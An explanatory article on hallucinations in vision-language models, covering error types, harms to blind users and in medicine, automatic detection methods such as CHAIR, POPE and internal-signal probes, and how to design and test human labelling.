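# Human supervision for detecting multimodal hallucinations, and what it costs to scale

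## What multimodal hallucinations are and why people check for them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text and images, and often video, as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, draft medical reports and read labels aloud to blind users. A multimodal hallucination is a statement in a model's output that its image, video or audio input contradicts or does not support, such as a mention of a dog in the description of a photograph with no dog in it. These statements are usually fluent and plausible, so a person or program has to compare the text with the input to find the error.

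*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024; first posted in 2023) describes these errors as "hard to programatically detect and often requires human supervision, which can be costly" (spelling and grammar as in the original). The paper put hallucinated text at 30% of the output of InstructBLIP, then a leading VLM. The quotation makes two claims: software struggles to detect hallucinations, so people often have to, and paying those people can be expensive. Either claim could be true without the other. A good enough detector, meaning any automatic system that marks hallucinations, would remove the need for people however much they charged, and cheaper labelling would help even if detectors stayed poor. Gunjal and colleagues themselves hired people to help train a detector, so they saw a large role for software once the human work was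 done.

### How a VLM can write what the image does not show

Most VLMs have three parts, according to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. An interface, often a small neural network, converts those numbers into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A few models, such as Fuyu-8B, skip the separate encoder and feed patches of the image almost directly into the language model.

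At each step the language model computes a probability for every possible next token. For an image $v$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Only $v$ carries information about the picture. The question and the earlier words also affect each new word, and so does everything the language model absorbed from its training text, in which pirates tend to have parrots. Researchers call the answer a model would favour without the image its prior. Nothing in the formula guarantees that the image outweighs it.

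Training can make hallucinations even more likely. Bai and colleagues point out that developers have far less paired image-and-text data than plain text, and that much of the paired data comes from the web, with captions that don't match the images. For the later stage of training, some developers had a text-only model write conversations about images it had no access to. Those conversations rarely included questions whose correct answer was "no", and models trained on them tended to answer "yes" to whatever a user asked.

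*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) measured how often a model's prior outweighs the image. It used images that break expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, and kept an image for a given model only if the model favoured the expected answer (parrot) without the image. With the image, eleven open models favoured the correct answer in 64 to 82% of cases on the main image set, and the expected one in the rest. Blurring the image lowered the share of correct answers, and a stronger prior lowered it on nearly every model. Clarity also mattered in three commercial models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). Sharpening an image that was already clear did not help. But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so knowing that a photograph is blurry and the expected answer obvious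 is not enough to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

There is some evidence that visual information reaches the language model but is overridden before the model answers. Inside the model, attention layers move information from the image to the answer, and feed-forward layers transform it. *FADE* (2026) measured how far each kind of layer pushed the output towards the right answer in 40 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones. Attention layers pushed towards the right answer in both groups, but feed-forward layers in the middle of the network did so only in the correct outputs and pushed away from it in the wrong ones. Ten wrong outputs is a very small sample, though Vankadaru and DuTell cite earlier studies that also recovered the visual evidence from a model's internal activity when the prior overrode it.

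VLMs can even describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, melanoma and heart attack were among the most common answers. They distinguish this from hallucination, a term they reserve for false details added to an input the model did receive. Either way, people checking outputs can't take a detailed description as proof that the model used the image. A good test score doesn't prove it either, since four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six standard benchmarks with the images removed.

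### The kinds of error, on one photograph

A photograph of a kitchen might show a grey cat sitting under a table, with two mugs and a carton labelled "oat milk" on the table. A VLM might caption it "A black cat sits on the table next to three mugs, a bowl of fruit and a carton of goat milk."

| Words in the caption | What the photograph shows | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "a bowl of fruit" | no bowl and no fruit | invented object |
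| "black" | a grey cat | wrong attribute |
| "on the table" | the cat under the table | wrong relation |
| "three mugs" | two mugs | miscount |
| "goat milk" | "oat milk" | misread text |

Researchers classify hallucinations differently. Bai and colleagues use three types (category, attribute and relation) and put miscounts under attribute. *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses eight, with separate types for wrong reading and wrong numbers. The labels in SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 items in four languages from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus and colleagues, 2026), are close to those in the table above. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) lists them as invention, mischaracterization, OCR problem (misread text), miscounting and other.

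Which kind of hallucination is most common depends on how they are measured. Inventions and mischaracterizations make up 80 to 88% of the errors in SHEEP, according to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026). *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested each kind separately and found GPT-5.2 wrong on 14.5% of items about whether an object exists, 23.3% about attributes and 28.5% about relations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 22%, 26% and 37%. Part of the difference between the two papers' results probably comes from the tests, because a model that describes a picture freely may hardly mention relations.

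If the caption had left out the mugs, it would be incomplete but not hallucinated. Most studies exclude omissions, partly because people who judge captions mind them less than false statements.

The words "does not support" in the definition are harder to apply than "contradicts". If the caption placed the kitchen in Lisbon, it might be right, and someone who knows Lisbon might even guess the city from the tiles, but nothing in the photograph confirms it. SHEEP's definition covers text that is "unsupported by or contradictory to" the image, and *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* found that annotators had marked correct guesses about a photograph's location as hallucinations.

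A caption can also make a false claim about the world. If the caption called cats a kind of rodent, a checker would need a reference book to refute it, because the photograph wouldn't help. Surveys call a mismatch with the input a faithfulness error and a mismatch with established knowledge a factuality error. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) counts both as hallucination, but the definition used here covers only mismatches with the input. Some cases are borderline. Chen and colleagues' examples of factuality errors include a model mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids and another mistaking an X-ray of lungs with COVID-19 for one of healthy lungs. The images contradict these answers, but only a checker who recognises the building or can read an X-ray will notice.

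Video adds events and their order, so a description can say a man closes a door when he opens it. *OmniHallu* (2026), which covers image, video and audio, treats events as a separate category and devotes a quarter of its 10,000 test samples to them. In audio, the typical error is a misheard word. In image generation, it is the picture that has to match the text. Chen and colleagues show a generated image of pears for a prompt that asked for peaches, and a triangular clock where the prompt specified an oval one.

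### Why the errors matter for safety

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report what American adults said about AI image descriptions in a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey on AI use. One participant had used AI to read the directions on a tube of topical medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant caught the error because it was absurd. Of the blind and low-vision people who used AI image descriptions, 21% had been harmed by a mistake, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users cannot look for themselves and some of them rely on the descriptions for medical and financial papers.

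*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, the app got 122 (22%) wrong or partly wrong. For questions about printed text the share was 35%, and the mistakes included wrong cooking times and medicine doses. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it. The app found none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. GPT-4o is now an old model and its error rates don't carry over to current ones, but a user who can't see the mould is no better able to check a newer model's answer.

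In medicine, the checker may need years of training. For *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had GPT-4o write reports on 1,816 images from inside the gut and asked gastroenterologists to check them sentence by sentence. Only 30% of the reports were entirely correct.

### What a human label is

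An annotator is a person who compares an input with a model's output and records, as labels, which parts of the output are right. Gunjal and colleagues used span labels, which apply to stretches of text. Their annotators marked each span as Accurate, Inaccurate, Analysis (for interpretation, such as a remark that the cat seems hungry) or, as a last resort, Unsure. Khanal and colleagues had gastroenterologists label whole sentences and then rewrite the wrong ones. For the kitchen caption, a sentence label would show only that something is wrong, while span labels would show all five errors. Both kinds of label are judgements on which two careful annotators can differ, so a project also has to test their agreement.

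Developers can use labels to measure how often a model hallucinates. If annotators find a hallucination in 60 of 500 sentences, the error rate is 12%, which a developer can compare with the next version's. Developers can also use the same labels to train the model to produce accurate text more often and hallucinations less often. They can train the model on the labels directly, or first train a reward model, which learns from the labels to score new outputs that no person has read.

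### Precision, recall and AUROC

People also use labels to measure how good a detector is. For example, human labelers might mark 20 of 100 sentences as containing a hallucination, and a detector might flag 25 sentences, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of wrong sentences that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A detector can easily raise one of these numbers at the expense of the other. If it flagged all 100 sentences, its recall would be 100% but its precision would be 20%.

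Many detectors give each sentence a score and let the user choose the cutoff below which a sentence is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the scores without needing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Suppose three correct sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two hallucinated ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. When Vankadaru and DuTell used image clarity and prior strength to predict whether a model's answer would match the image, their AUROC was between 60 and 71%.

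A high AUROC does not guarantee high precision, because precision also depends on how common the errors are. For example, a detector might catch 80% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. Among 1,000 sentences with 200 errors, it would flag 160 real errors and 80 correct sentences, a precision of 67%. If the captioner (the model being checked) improved until only 20 sentences in 1,000 were wrong, the same detector would flag 16 real errors and 98 correct sentences. Its recall would still be 80%, but its precision would drop to 14%, and a person reviewing the flagged sentences would read about seven for every error found.

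## What automatic checks can and cannot show

The cheapest way to find hallucinations without paying annotators is to compare a caption with a record that people have already made of the image. Most images have no such record, so software has to either look for the claimed objects in the image or examine the captioning model's internal computations for signs of uncertainty.

### Comparing a caption with a list of objects

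Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the best-known check of the first kind, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It works on COCO, a public collection of photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds, such as people, surfboards and birds, and also wrote captions. The CHAIR program turns each word of a new caption into the singular, uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to one of the 80 kinds (here, person), and looks up each object in the photograph's record. It then computes two scores, one per object and one per sentence:

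$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a man carrying a blue surfboard along a beach while three gulls fly to the right. A captioner writes, "A man carries a yellow surfboard as two gulls fly left."

| Words in the caption | What the photograph shows | CHAIR's result |
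|---|---|---|
| "man" | a man | person, on record |
| "surfboard" | a surfboard | surfboard, on record |
| "gulls" | gulls | bird, on record |
| "yellow" | a blue surfboard | no check |
| "two" | three gulls | no check |
| "left" | gulls flying right | no check |

The caption has three errors but gets a perfect result, with a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 0/3 and a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 0/1. Adding "beside a dog" would raise the scores to 1/4 and 1/1, but adding "beside a lighthouse" would leave them at zero, because lighthouses are not among the 80 kinds of object that CHAIR checks.

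String matching also produces false alarms. "Orange" is on the list as a fruit, so an orange shirt can count as a hallucinated orange. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the word from its main tests for this reason.

CHAIR needs no annotators when it runs because it relies on work they did beforehand. Rohrbach and colleagues needed two kinds of annotation, COCO's object outlines and its human-written captions. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, so without the captions, a correct mention of a coffee table would have counted as a hallucination. The captions alone were not enough either, since people rarely mention everything in a scene. Using only one of the two sources made the measured hallucination rate too high. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) lists the same problem, incomplete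 annotation, among its reasons for running a human study as well as the automatic benchmarks.

CHAIR scores also depend on how the user words the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five VLMs for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 33% to 63% for LLaVA and from 25% to 77% for mPLUG-Owl. Length explains part of the rise, since mPLUG-Owl's captions became almost three times as long and a longer caption has more room for at least one error. But the share of the objects mentioned by mPLUG-Owl that were hallucinated also doubled, from 15% to 30%. Two CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts and caption lengths are similar. Researchers still use the metric, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reported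 it on 500 COCO images.

### Yes-or-no questions, and what happened when people checked the answers

Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which does not use captions. The common setup has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, all of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three are about objects on the image's list and three are about objects not on it. POPE's three versions differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version uses any absent objects, the popular version uses those most common in the collection, and the adversarial version uses those that often appear with the objects in the image, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop and a mouse.

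Each answer in POPE is one word, so the scoring program needs no synonym list and caption length no longer matters. POPE quickly showed that training had given early VLMs a habit of answering "yes". On the random version, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes to more than 95% of the questions and were right on little more than half of them.

POPE measures how a model answers questions, though, not whether a particular caption is right. A model might say there is no dog when asked, yet still mention one in a description. Li and colleagues also left number, attributes and position to later work, so POPE would miss the same errors in the surfboard caption that CHAIR does.

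POPE's answers come from COCO's annotators, and many of the answers are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled all 500 images by agreement. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, and the errors were mostly cases where annotators had missed something small, such as a person behind glass.

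These errors changed the ranking of models. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

When 17 models were ranked by their average F1 over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first with the old labels to tenth with the new ones, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. This is probably because wrong "yes" labels favor models that answer yes too easily. If a photograph of a scooter is wrongly labeled as showing a motorcycle, a model gets a point for answering that there is a motorcycle and loses it for correctly answering no. InternVL2.5-26B had answered yes to 54% of the questions and InternVL2.5-78B to 44%. The top ten models' old scores were also within 1.3 points of each other, so even a small number of wrong labels could reorder them.

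Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a score that predicts which of a VLM's answers are reliable. On the same answers, the score's AUROC was 80.5% with POPE's original labels and 89.6% with the RePOPE labels. Of 234 answers that SpecLook had accepted and POPE had marked as wrong, 137 turned out to be right, 41 were ambiguous, and 56 were real errors.

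Labeling errors matter more as models improve. A few bad labels make little difference when a model gets a third of the questions wrong, but if it gets only a few percent wrong, most of its apparent errors may be errors in the answer key, and someone has to look at the images again to find out. POPE is still used to test new detectors. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) used it along with a second test built on Pascal VOC, whose annotations cover only 20 kinds of object.

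### Getting beyond 80 objects

Several successors to CHAIR remove the fixed list. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract objects, including phrases such as "purple shirt", from both a caption and human reference captions of the same image. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference set. A second model turns each phrase into a vector so that a program can compare their meanings and pair each object in the caption with one in the reference set. A low similarity suggests a hallucination. If the reference set has a dog, "wolf" scores higher than "potato". The least similar pair determines the caption's score.

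Petryk and colleagues compared ALOHa with CHAIR on 400 captions in which experts had marked the hallucinations, including wrong verbs and relations. ALOHa identified a hallucinated item in only 20% of the captions that had one, and CHAIR in only 7%. CHAIR did better when the errors were COCO objects that a program had swapped for similar ones, such as a car for a bus. It found the swapped object in 79% of cases, against ALOHa's 40%. On the same kind of swap with objects from outside COCO, ALOHa found 45% and CHAIR 14%. CHAIR's fixed list therefore works well only for the objects on it, while ALOHa's looser comparison covers more objects but is less accurate on the listed ones. Comparing by meaning can also miss errors, as when ALOHa gave a high score to a hallucinated "electric guitar" because the reference mentioned a guitar.

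ALOHa still needs good reference captions. OpenCHAIR, another successor from 2024, starts with captions and uses an image generator to make matching pictures, so the captions serve as references. But those captions are short and usually describe a single object, as Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVFact*. A company that wants to check captions of its users' photographs has neither kind of reference.

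### Tools that look at the image

Without references, a checker has to use the image. UniHD, a pipeline from *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), does this with separate tools. A language model first splits an answer into claims. The pipeline then chooses a tool for each claim, such as an object detector for "a bowl of fruit" or a text reader for "a carton of goat milk". A VLM compares each claim with what the tools returned and gives a verdict with a reason. On the kitchen photograph, the text reader would ideally return "oat milk", and the VLM could easily reject the "goat milk" claim.

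Such a pipeline can check only part of the surfboard caption with standard tools. An object detector can find the gulls, and a program can count the boxes around them. But there is no standard tool for determining which way the gulls are flying, so that question goes back to a VLM, the type of model that made the error.

Wysoczańska and colleagues measured how well the tools themselves work. Their method, OVFact, has a language model list the objects in a caption with their visual attributes. An object detector and a segmentation model (which assigns regions of the image to concepts such as water or sky) each search for every item. If either finds it, the item counts as grounded, and the precision of the caption is

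$$\text{OVFact}_{\text{Prec}} = \frac{\text{items found in the image}}{\text{items named in the caption}}$$

For captions from four VLMs, OVFact's precision agreed with human judgements 72% of the time and ALOHa agreed 49% of the time, even though only ALOHa had human reference captions.

They also ran the tools on human-written captions, where nearly every object mentioned should be in the image. On 100 detailed captions from the DOCCI dataset, the language model extracted 97% of the objects, but the detector and the segmentation model together found only 72% of them in the images. That figure fell to 46% without the detector and to 62% without the segmentation model. Objects that were distant, very specific or partly hidden were the hardest to detect.

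If the tools miss 28% of real objects, "not found" is poor evidence that an object isn't there. Suppose a set of captions names 100 real objects and 10 invented ones, and the tools find none of the invented ones. They would flag 38 objects, 28 real and 10 invented, for a precision of 26%. Precision could be higher in practice, because VLM captions may name objects that are easier to detect than the ones DOCCI's writers named. But a person reviewing the flags would still spend much of the time confirming that the captions were right.

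A noisy score can still be good enough for selecting training data. Wysoczańska and colleagues used OVFact to rank about 100,000 machine-written captions and trained a captioner on the best 20%. In 68% of comparisons, people preferred its captions to those of a captioner trained on the whole set. Discarding a good caption by mistake does little harm when there are plenty of others, but in a medical report each flag matters. Wysoczańska and colleagues say that medical images would need specialised tools. OVFact also does not check relations between objects.

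### Signals from the captioner

A cheaper idea is to use what the captioner computed anyway, starting with the probability $p_t$ of each token it chose. A low probability may mean that the model was unsure. The usual score is the negative log likelihood, $-\ln p_t$, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2. A related score, entropy, takes in all the words $w$ the model could have chosen:

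$$H_t = -\sum_w p_t(w) \ln p_t(w)$$

It is high when the probability is spread over many words.

Entropy and probability scores both mix uncertainty about the image with uncertainty about wording. A captioner that splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch" has high entropy, even though either word would be right. If the model's prior strongly favours a parrot on a pirate's shoulder, "parrot" gets a high probability even when the bird is an eagle.

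Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the two scores on captions that six open VLMs each wrote for 5,000 COCO images, using CHAIR to label the objects. The scores had average AUROCs of 70% and 72%. Five methods that use the model's internal activity did better, averaging between 73% and 81%. Some measure the model's attention to the image as it writes a word, and others compare the word's internal representation with those of parts of the image.

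The researchers then tried a detector that uses only an object's position in the caption and ignores the image and the words. The later an object appears, the more likely the detector is to label it a hallucination. Its average AUROC was 79.7%, close to the best internal method's 81.3%. Position predicts hallucinations well in ordinary captions because VLMs tend to name large, obvious objects first and small, doubtful ones later.

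Three further experiments suggested that some of the internal methods were mostly measuring position themselves:

- When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, its hallucination score dropped. For the two methods based on attention, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop.
- When they replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the caption, those two methods performed almost as well as before on the main test model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. The word-probability scores fell to chance or below, so they at least depended on the image.
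- When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier in the caption, and the two attention methods fell close to chance.

The last request is realistic, since a blind user might make it when looking for a dropped key. A developer who had chosen a detector by its AUROC on ordinary captions would have had no warning.

Other detectors learn from examples. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, averaged each set of internal numbers over all the tokens of an answer to get a vector $\bar{e}$, and computed the probability of a hallucination as

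$$p = \sigma(w^\top \bar{e} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled answers. They trained hundreds of such probes on different parts of the model, kept up to ten that worked well together, and trained one more classifier to combine them. On three VLMs and two sets of questions, the best version for each combination had an AUROC between 76 and 87%. These numbers cover more than hallucination in the sense used here, because every answer that disagreed with the reference answer counted as hallucinated. A model that read a chart correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake would be included.

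HalluShift++ combines several signals, including word probabilities, attention and changes in the internal representation from layer to layer. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* presents SHEEP, a dataset in which three annotators per item marked hallucinated spans, and adapts HalluShift++ to label every token. The adapted version runs every answer through one open VLM, LLaVA-NeXT, whichever model wrote it, and trains a classifier on the signals. F1 was between 0.20 and 0.22 when the classifier had to name the kind of error, and between 0.28 and 0.40 when it only had to separate hallucinated tokens from correct ones. In the easier task, recall was reasonable at 67 to 85%, but precision was only 18 to 27%, so roughly three in four flagged tokens were correct.

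These numbers look much worse than an AUROC of 80%, partly because most tokens in SHEEP are correct and precision drops when errors are rare. The task is also harder, since SHEEP includes miscounts and misread text and the detector has to find the exact words. The original HalluShift++ scores larger units, such as an object or a relation, so the test measures how well errors can be located token by token more than how well the method works as designed. That is still the relevant test for someone who wants software to mark the wrong words in a caption.

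### Where the human labels come in

Of the detectors above, only the raw scores, such as word probability or position, need no training labels. The probes and HalluShift++ learn from examples marked as right or wrong, and those marks usually come from people, directly or indirectly. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers on word probabilities, using 1,400 statements that people had labelled. The classifiers performed about as well as strong VLMs asked to judge the same statements, and used much less computing. Miyazato and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the answers by comparing them with reference answers that people had written. *MetaToken* (2024) took its labels from CHAIR, which relies on COCO's human annotations.

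A score that requires no training still needs a cutoff, and choosing one takes labelled examples. A reviewer can't interpret a negative log likelihood of 1.2 without knowing what share of the words scoring above 1.2 are wrong. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* also tested EUQ, a method that estimates a model's uncertainty without training. With cutoffs set on labelled data, EUQ had an F1 of 0.20 to 0.24 for separating hallucinated tokens from correct ones.

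The source of the labelled data also matters. When the SHEEP researchers reset HalluShift++'s cutoff using labelled answers from four of the VLMs, or answers written by people, F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.08. When they used answers from LLaVA-NeXT, the model whose internal signals the detector read, F1 fell slightly on every source. The researchers suspect that this overlap biased the cutoff. For text-only models, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that their performance depended on the task and the model. Access to internal signals raised the best achievable scores but did not reliably improve results. If the same holds for images, a developer who changes the captioner or the type of question should expect to collect some new labels, at least enough to retest the detector.

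Combining detectors can make better use of existing labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all seven of their methods plus position, and it reached an AUROC of 89% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 83% for position alone. The word-probability scores improved the combination even though they were among the weakest on their own. The classifier was trained on 5,000 further COCO images, again with CHAIR's labels, so the result covers only objects on COCO's list and not attributes such as the colour of a surfboard.

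### Is checking as hard as describing?

There is a general reason to expect these results. Software can often check other software by running it. To test a sorting function, for example, a tester can give it lists and check the output without understanding how the function works. Captions can't be checked this way because nobody has a complete record of what an image shows. COCO, one of the most careful attempts at such a record, labels only 80 kinds of object and leaves out colour and direction. Even the labels for those 80 contain the errors that Neuhaus and Hein found.

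Without a record, the checker has to get the facts from the image, which is the task the captioner has just failed at. A program that could do this reliably would make a better captioner, and developers would use it as one. On this view, checkers can't be much more accurate than captioners, and the errors that remain are the ones both miss.

Checking one claim can be easier than writing a whole description. To check "a yellow surfboard", a program can find the surfboard, enlarge that part of the image and identify the colour. The captioner had to select what to mention and write it all in one pass, with its earlier words influencing each new one. The checker can assess each claim without the influence of those earlier words, and it can use more computing time per claim than a captioner could use per word.

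How good the reply is depends on where the error came from. Chen, Yang and colleagues sorted hallucinations by feeding the finished caption back into the model with a blank grey image. If the model still predicted the same wrong object, the error probably came from the prior and the preceding text. A checker doesn't need better vision than the captioner to catch such an error, because the image may have been clear enough. Other hallucinations disappeared with the grey image, which suggests the model had misread something in the photograph. The internal detectors clearly outperformed word probabilities on the errors that came from the text, but did little or no better on the errors that depended on the image. The argument about perception still mostly holds for errors that depended on the image, because a second look with the same vision encoder may well repeat the mistake, though a closer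 view or a different encoder might not.

The kind of error also matters. With a wrong colour or a misread label, the checker can zoom in and find positive evidence against the claim, such as a blue surfboard or the words "oat milk". An invented object has no location to zoom in on, so the checker has to search the whole image and infer the object's absence from not finding it, which is where OVFact's tools were weak. The reply is therefore most convincing for attributes and text, and less so for invented objects, which are among the most common errors in SHEEP. Relations and directions fall somewhere in between, because the objects are there to find but a close crop of one may cut out the other.

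Single questions about common objects are already fairly easy for models. With RePOPE's labels, the best of the 17 models, all open and from 2025 or earlier, had an F1 of 94%. But questions about relations remain harder even for current models, as *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* found with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### How much of the 2023 claim survives

The first half of Gunjal and colleagues' claim, that software struggles to detect hallucinations, was already too strong for images that have a human-made list of objects, when the error involves an object on the list. String matching does well in that case, and CHAIR classified 92.5% of captions correctly on the swapped COCO objects. In other cases, the first half is still true of the methods described here. The internal-state detectors of 2026 rank outputs by risk much better than chance, so they can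 help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they are not yet accurate enough to mark wrong words without a person checking the marks.

People are still often needed, but for different work. Nobody has to read every caption, because a detector trained on 1,400 labelled statements can score millions of new ones. Instead, people produce the labels it learns from, set its cutoff and test it. The first two jobs may shrink. A VLM asked directly to judge an output, for example, needs no training labels of its own and gives a verdict without a cutoff. Testing is harder to give up, because a developer can only learn how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with more reliable labels. RePOPE shows that two people and 500 images can be enough for this, but also that the labels have to be better than the ones most benchmarks inherited.

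## Setting up human labelling and testing the labels

A team that wants better labels than POPE's first has to decide which outputs to label, how finely, in which categories, who should label them and how many people should see each item. SHEEP, the dataset from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, is a useful example because its researchers published their guidelines, every annotator's marks and several measures of agreement. Its 20,000 items are split equally between English, French, Italian and Chinese, and each has a photograph, a question and an answer. Five open VLMs wrote 18,400 of the answers, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. Three annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each answer and assigned each span one of five error types.

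The researchers wanted plenty of errors, so they drew on two sources of difficult material. HaloQuest has questions that assume something false about the image, and VISaGE has photographs of oddities such as three-legged cats. The share of wrong answers in SHEEP is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models go wrong on ordinary photographs.

### How finely to label

Giving each answer a single label is quickest, but a ten-sentence description with one wrong colour then gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. Sentence labels narrow down where the error is and span labels locate it, but annotators disagree more about spans. For this reason, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) mainly used sentence labels in *HalDec-Bench*, a set of 104,000 labelled sentences for testing detectors. They also reasoned that anyone who knows which sentence is wrong can easily find the wrong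 words.

A project can turn span labels into sentence labels later, but it can't recover spans from sentence labels. Gunjal and colleagues, who labelled spans in 16,000 descriptions, counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was. Few of their sentences were only partly inaccurate, so the conversion lost little detail. They also let annotators skip a few words in sentences with many segments, and treated unmarked words as accurate. This saves effort, but nobody can tell afterwards whether an annotator checked an unmarked word or overlooked it.

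The SHEEP researchers had annotators label spans. They required annotators to mark the fewest characters that someone would need to edit or delete to make the answer correct, and to avoid marking whole sentences. In the kitchen caption, annotators would mark "black" and not "A black cat sits".

The list of error types was kept short so that annotators could apply it reliably, and it came with a test for the two most common types. An error is an invention if the object isn't in the image, and a mischaracterization if the object is there but the answer misdescribes it. Annotators and writers still confused these two types most often. For example, if a caption mentions a dog on the sofa and the photograph shows a brown cushion there, either label is defensible. A team that only needs an error rate can avoid this problem by not labelling error types.

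### Guesses, hedges and claims nobody can check

SHEEP's annotators had to mark factual claims that they could not confirm from the image. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere in the tropics, but "a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. If an answer calls a man a teacher, the annotator marks "teacher" unless the image makes his job very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class.

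Under the guidelines, annotators were to leave hedges such as "it looks like" unmarked and judge the claim that follows. Annotators could apply this rule differently. Given "it might be a beach in Thailand", one could mark "Thailand" as unsupported, while another could decide that the beach really might be in Thailand and mark nothing.

Other projects gave annotators options besides accurate and inaccurate. Gunjal and colleagues used the Analysis and Unsure labels, though they counted implausible interpretations as inaccurate. Saito and colleagues added an "unknown" label for objects too small to recognise and for things a photograph can't show, such as a smell or the wind. They left the unknown sentences out of their tests, whereas Gunjal and colleagues counted unsure sentences as inaccurate.

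The error rate depends on how a team treats sentences that annotators can't decide about. Suppose annotators read 1,000 sentences, find 100 wrong and can't decide about 50. The error rate is 10.5% if the team drops the 50, 15% if it counts them as wrong and 10% if it counts them as right. Two published error rates are comparable only if both teams treated undecided sentences the same way.

### Which outputs to label

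SHEEP has three samples. For the random one, the researchers drew 9,200 answers from the five VLMs without looking at them first. This is the only sample that can give an error rate for the models. Its disadvantage is that it contains few examples of rare errors, such as misread text. As captioners improve, every kind of error becomes rare. Saito and colleagues found errors in 26.6% of sentences from ShareGPT, a captioner from 2023, but in only 6.5% of those from GPT-5. To collect 1,000 wrong sentences, annotators would have to read about 3,800 from ShareGPT and 15,400 from GPT-5.

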